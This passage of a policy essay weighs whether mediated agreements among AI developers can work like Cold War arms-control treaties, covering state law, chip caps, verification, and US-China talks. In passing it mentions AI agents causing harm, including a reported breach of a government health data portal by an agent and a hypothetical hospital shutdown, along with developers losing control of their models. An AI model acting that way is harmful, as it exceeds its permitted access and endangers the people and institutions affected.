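- Companies would have to report more incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
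- The state could cap the development and use of AI that improves itself without human input.

The first two would give evaluators and adjudicators the backing of a regulator, as INPO had. The third could preserve a limit on AI-run research even if every signatory abandoned the voluntary one. But these are only recommendations, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide what happens to them. Congress could also override state laws on AI.

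A statute can become outdated as technology changes. National Law Review suggests that lawmakers could require effective controls and independent tests, and leave many technical details to companies and evaluators. Such a law would probably stay current longer than one that prescribed how to build a model, but it might leave out the terms companies are most tempted to drop.

California's earlier law, SB 53, shows the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for the law. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 didn't stop Anthropic from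 removing the pause pledge. To preserve a waiting period, lawmakers would have to write the period into the law, with a penalty large enough to matter to a company of Anthropic's size.

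## How far the comparison with diplomacy between states holds

Much of the advice on mediating between AI developers comes from diplomacy between states, and the developers draw the comparison themselves. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that when Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI in June 2026, it gave few details but pointed to arms control agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the idea an extremely complex form of arms control, since it needs laboratories "in multiple countries" to agree. The employees' July statement, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also treats the two levels alike, describing pressure on "each company—and country" not to slow down alone.

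### The argument and its premises

In its strongest form, the argument for treating developers like states runs as follows:

1. Some rivals distrust each other but share a danger.
2. None of them can afford to stop alone.
3. Outsiders have helped states in this position to reach agreements.
4. AI developers resemble those states in the ways that made outsiders useful.
5. An outsider could therefore probably help AI developers too.

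American and Soviet leaders in 1963 needed little persuading that they shared a danger. They knew what nuclear weapons had done to two Japanese cities, and they had come close to war over Cuba the year before. AI developers have had break-ins but no disaster, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia denies that one is coming. However, developers have a selfish reason for caution that arms negotiators mostly lacked. A developer could lose control of its own model, while a government has fairly little to fear from its own missiles.

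Whether it is in a state's interest to stop racing alone depends on how harmful racing is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the view of people who want their country to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every mental task. On this view, the outcome is worth 3 to each state if neither races, 2 if both do, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the two face a strict prisoner's dilemma.

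The paper objects that racing itself creates dangers, including loss of control and a war to stop the leader. Suppose, for illustration, that these dangers lower each side's payoff by 1.5 if one side races and by 2.5 if both do. Racing alone then brings 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back together. But a state whose rival races still does better by racing too, because it gets −0.5 instead of −1.5. The states then face an assurance problem, as many developers seem to.

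Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. Their case was easier to make in 2025 than it has been since September 2026, when, according to the blogger Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese official who heard that could reasonably conclude that the United States would race.

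Outsiders have helped states reach agreements, but most of the evidence comes from armed conflict, including the research on ripeness, biased mediators and lasting settlements, and the example of Dayton. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated their main arms control treaties directly, with outsiders playing only a minor role. The comparison therefore relies on peace negotiations for evidence about mediators and on arms control for evidence about limiting a technology.

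One outsider did help in the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban were stuck on how many times a year each side could inspect suspicious tremors on the other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed the Americans had hinted they would accept three inspections, and felt cheated when they asked for more. President Kennedy asked Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who was about to visit Khrushchev, to assure him that this was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins had no power over either man, and he didn't resolve the dispute over numbers. But he could carry a message that neither government could easily deliver itself, and much of a mediator's work between AI developers would be carrying such messages.

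### Where companies are easier to bring together

Rival companies in one country are subject to a government that can compel them all, while states have no such authority above them. This helps during negotiations, because each company has to compare the proposed deal with the rule that officials might otherwise impose. But the advantage depends on the government's willingness to use its power. As long as Washington refuses to limit the pace of development, American developers are in much the same position as states when they negotiate over pace.

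Agreements between companies are also easier to enforce than agreements between states. A court or arbitrator can order a developer to honor a contract, while the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved accept its jurisdiction.

Employees of an AI developer can leave to work for a rival. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, argued against nuclear tests from inside the programme, but he couldn't take a job at an American weapons laboratory. AI researchers who have worked at two rival companies know how both behave, which gives a mediator a source of information that diplomats seldom have.

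Losing is also less final for a company than for a state. A defeated state may lose its independence, whereas a developer that falls behind can sell itself, move into another business or accept compensation. States make such payments too. The United States has given Egypt and Israel billions of dollars in aid since they made peace in 1979. But a company can also buy its rival outright.

Competition law also restricts these deals. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug company can break the law by paying a competitor to delay a cheaper version of its drug. If developer A paid developer B to postpone a model, a court could easily find the same violation. A merger would need approval from competition authorities and would leave fewer developers with more power. Compensation carries the least legal risk when it takes the form of safety tools or a government-approved fund.

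### Where companies are harder to bring together

States can make agreements that would be illegal between companies. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap how many missile launchers each could have. Two manufacturers that agreed to cap their output in this way would break competition law. Diplomats never faced that problem, so mediators can't learn how to deal with it from the diplomatic record.

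Conceding too much can threaten a chief executive's position, much as it can a political leader's. Political leaders who make concessions can lose elections, and Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Yitzhak Rabin of Israel were assassinated. Investors can in theory replace a chief executive, but the founders of Meta and Google's parent company hold most of the votes, and Anthropic's founders hold a narrow majority on general matters. OpenAI's history suggests that staff may matter more than shareholders. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, almost all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A mediator should therefore find out what a company's researchers and investors would each accept.

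Investors still influence what a company can offer, whereas a state doesn't usually finance its weapons by promising lenders that it will win. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development before Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

Newcomers can enter the AI industry much faster than countries can build nuclear weapons. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964, after years of work. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. But a newcomer at the frontier still needs an enormous number of advanced chips, so hardware limits entry more than ideas do.

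The technology also changes faster than diplomats work. The talks that produced the 1972 limits took two and a half years. Talks of that length starting from Amodei's September essay would end in March 2029. A mediator between developers needs modest terms that the companies can sign within weeks and revise often, unlike most treaties between governments.

Commercial pressure may also make restraint harder than scientific rivalry does. In 1975, after voluntarily pausing some experiments, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA research. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientists can sometimes restrain themselves like this but that commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Asilomar is weaker evidence about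 companies than about scientists, because hardly anyone was selling genetic engineering in 1975.

Soldiers on both sides of a ceasefire line can see whether the other side has stopped fighting, but nobody outside a data centre can see whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. People who disagree about AI agreements therefore keep returning to two Cold War treaties and what each side could see under them.

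### What the Cold War treaties counted

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 forbade nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. Aircraft and ground stations could detect an explosion in the air from far away, but an underground test was hard to tell from a small earthquake. A complete ban would have required inspectors on the ground, and the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Once the negotiators dropped underground tests from the proposed ban, they finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

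The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended most radioactive fallout but not the arms race. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty, underground. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. The equivalent for AI developers would be to agree first on publicly visible actions, such as release dates, and to expect competition to move to hidden ones, such as the internal use of unreleased models.

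The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the 1972 limits. Each side counted the other's missile launchers from satellites and promised not to hide its own. Satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a missile, so the agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both countries added thousands of warheads by fitting several to each missile. A second agreement in 1979 dealt with part of this problem. Once either country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying several.

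Amodei uses SALT as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI. According to Aditya Sinha, a policy analyst writing in The New Indian Express, the speed limit is the third of four levels of agreement that Amodei imagines with China, which range from a ban on biological weapons made with AI's help to a full pause. Sinha objects that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites count missiles. He adds that Amodei admits companies might get round limits on inputs such as computing power, but doesn't admit that a speed limit needs a measuring device nobody has built. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, makes a similar complaint about pacing in general in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, arguing that nobody can measure the frontier.

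One way to detect cheating is to count chips. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group that favours a global pause, says that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. To train a model well beyond today's best, a cheat would have to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and pass the work off as something else. The group proposes ending production of chips that can train new models and allowing only chips that run approved ones. It thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

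SALT I limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads each missile carried, and a cap on chips would similarly leave developers free to get more from each chip. If researchers doubled efficiency every eight months, the same chips would do eight times as much after two years. To hold progress steady, the cap would have to fall by half every eight months. If AI systems took over the research, efficiency could improve faster still, and the cap would weaken when the parties most needed it. The number of chips is therefore a better measure for an agreement to pause development than for one to slow it.

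A second answer to Sinha's objection is that outside evaluators can work inside the companies. The superpowers argued for years over a handful of inspections and didn't sign a treaty with intrusive ones until 1987. Embedded evaluators can't measure a rate of self-improvement either, but they could check whether a company is observing a waiting period. The objection is therefore strong against an agreement between Washington and Beijing, but much weaker against one among companies that already admit evaluators.

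| Limit | What rivals can see | What escapes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Explosions in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| SALT (1972) | Missile launchers | Extra warheads on each missile |
| Cap on chips (proposed) | Chip factories, sales and large data centres | Better use of each chip |
| Waiting period before a model may help with AI research (proposed) | Very little from outside; logs and staff from inside | Ideas that researchers carry from permitted projects |

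### The gap between company pacts and state pacts

A pact among American developers would not cover Chinese ones. If Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and keep up their present speed, four six-week waits would use up most of the American lead, unless the American companies made up some of the time. The signatories would probably feel pressure to leave the pact well before then.

Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips while the American companies slow down. His November essay supports talks with China on AI safety but favors keeping export controls in place. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked his plan as an attempt to preserve "Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants stronger protection against the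 theft and copying of American models. These measures make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they give China less reason to join.

Sinha bases a similar criticism on the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the weaker side stops racing once it fears a catastrophe enough, and a wider gap means it must be more afraid before it stops. He complains that Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing, although the data might do more to change Chinese minds. He also notes that any measure that slows China slows other countries, such as India. By contrast, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, favors extending the American lead because it would provide more time and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. Both effects are plausible. A lead helps with a bargain only if the leader is willing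 to trade some of it away, and neither Amodei nor Trump has offered to do that.

Governments don't hold most of the information that a pact between states would need. The United States and China agreed in September to warn each other about serious AI incidents. If an American company's agent shut down a hospital in Shanghai, the company would have to notice and tell the US government, and officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to China. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold. Incidents already cross borders. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

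A mediator could help the American developers agree on what counts as a serious incident and how soon to report it. If they did, their government could propose that definition to the Chinese government.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how the two levels can support each other. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986, which made it easier for the American government to press for them. The treaty then restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so foreign producers couldn't easily take over the market. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN's environment programme, gathered small groups of delegates for private talks and wrote compromise texts himself. But DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, whereas an AI developer has no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

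### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The September agreement, which came out of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, sets up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits as well as the incident channel. The two governments don't quite agree on what they are discussing. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

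They also differ about the dialogue's purpose. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, and its foreign ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). The United States has kept to narrower aims. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He had earlier mentioned agents that nobody can control, and non-state groups with cyber or biological weapons, as possible subjects.

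Bessent also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he expected Trump and Xi to advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

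Neither government has publicly offered to limit the pace of development. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be near the limit of what the two governments can agree on, because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks the dialogue could build some confidence. The two governments are discussing the first two of Amodei's levels, but not the speed limit.

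### A step towards a treaty or a substitute for one

Research on informal diplomacy supports treating company talks as a step toward binding rules. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts, with a focus on Latin America. They describe informal diplomacy, which includes companies, researchers and campaigners as well as officials, as a bridge to binding rules, not a replacement for them. The experts thought cooperation was most feasible in the near term on training officials, reporting incidents and agreeing on a shared vocabulary of risks.

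The same experts rated companies lowest of all the groups involved, largely because of their profit motive and secrecy. They trusted academics and civil society most but thought these groups lacked influence. The report recommends that companies send people who build the models instead of policy staff. These are opinions about what might work, since the project didn't measure the results of any talks. But they suggest outsiders will be slow to trust an agreement that companies negotiate only among themselves.

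The nuclear talks offer some support for using informal channels. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at one of the unofficial Pugwash conferences proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground tests, and Khrushchev took up the idea within months. It didn't produce a complete test ban, but it gave the governments a technical proposal to discuss while they disagreed about inspectors.

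Agreements between companies could similarly help states prepare to negotiate. If several developers used the same tests and evaluators for a year, diplomats would know which definitions worked and how companies had tried to evade them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Neither side would have to commit to a limit yet.

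Others see company agreements as a substitute for a treaty, either because a treaty won't come or because a voluntary deal would make one less likely. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, is pessimistic about treaties after interviewing arms control negotiators. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and says nobody can yet verify with confidence that China has stopped. He expects Trump and Xi to make an emergency deal only after an AI accident has killed many people.

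The history of SALT weakens his point about the Senate. Ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress approved the 1972 limits on launchers, which weren't a formal treaty. The Senate never voted on the 1979 agreement, yet both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986. His point about verification is harder to answer. If he is right, American developers may have to rely on an agreement among themselves for some years, and it will last only while they stay comfortably ahead of anyone outside it.

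The worry that a voluntary deal would delay a binding one is also partly justified. Legislators with little time may leave a problem alone if the companies seem to have solved it, and the speakers on ChinaTalk doubted that anything would survive without legislation. A mediator can reduce this risk through the terms of the agreement. The companies could publish their definitions and test results for governments to use, let foreign developers join on the same terms, and agree that the pact lapses when a law or treaty regulates the same things at least as strictly. They could also set an end date, so that to renew the pact they must explain publicly why it is still needed and what progress governments have made towards replacing it.
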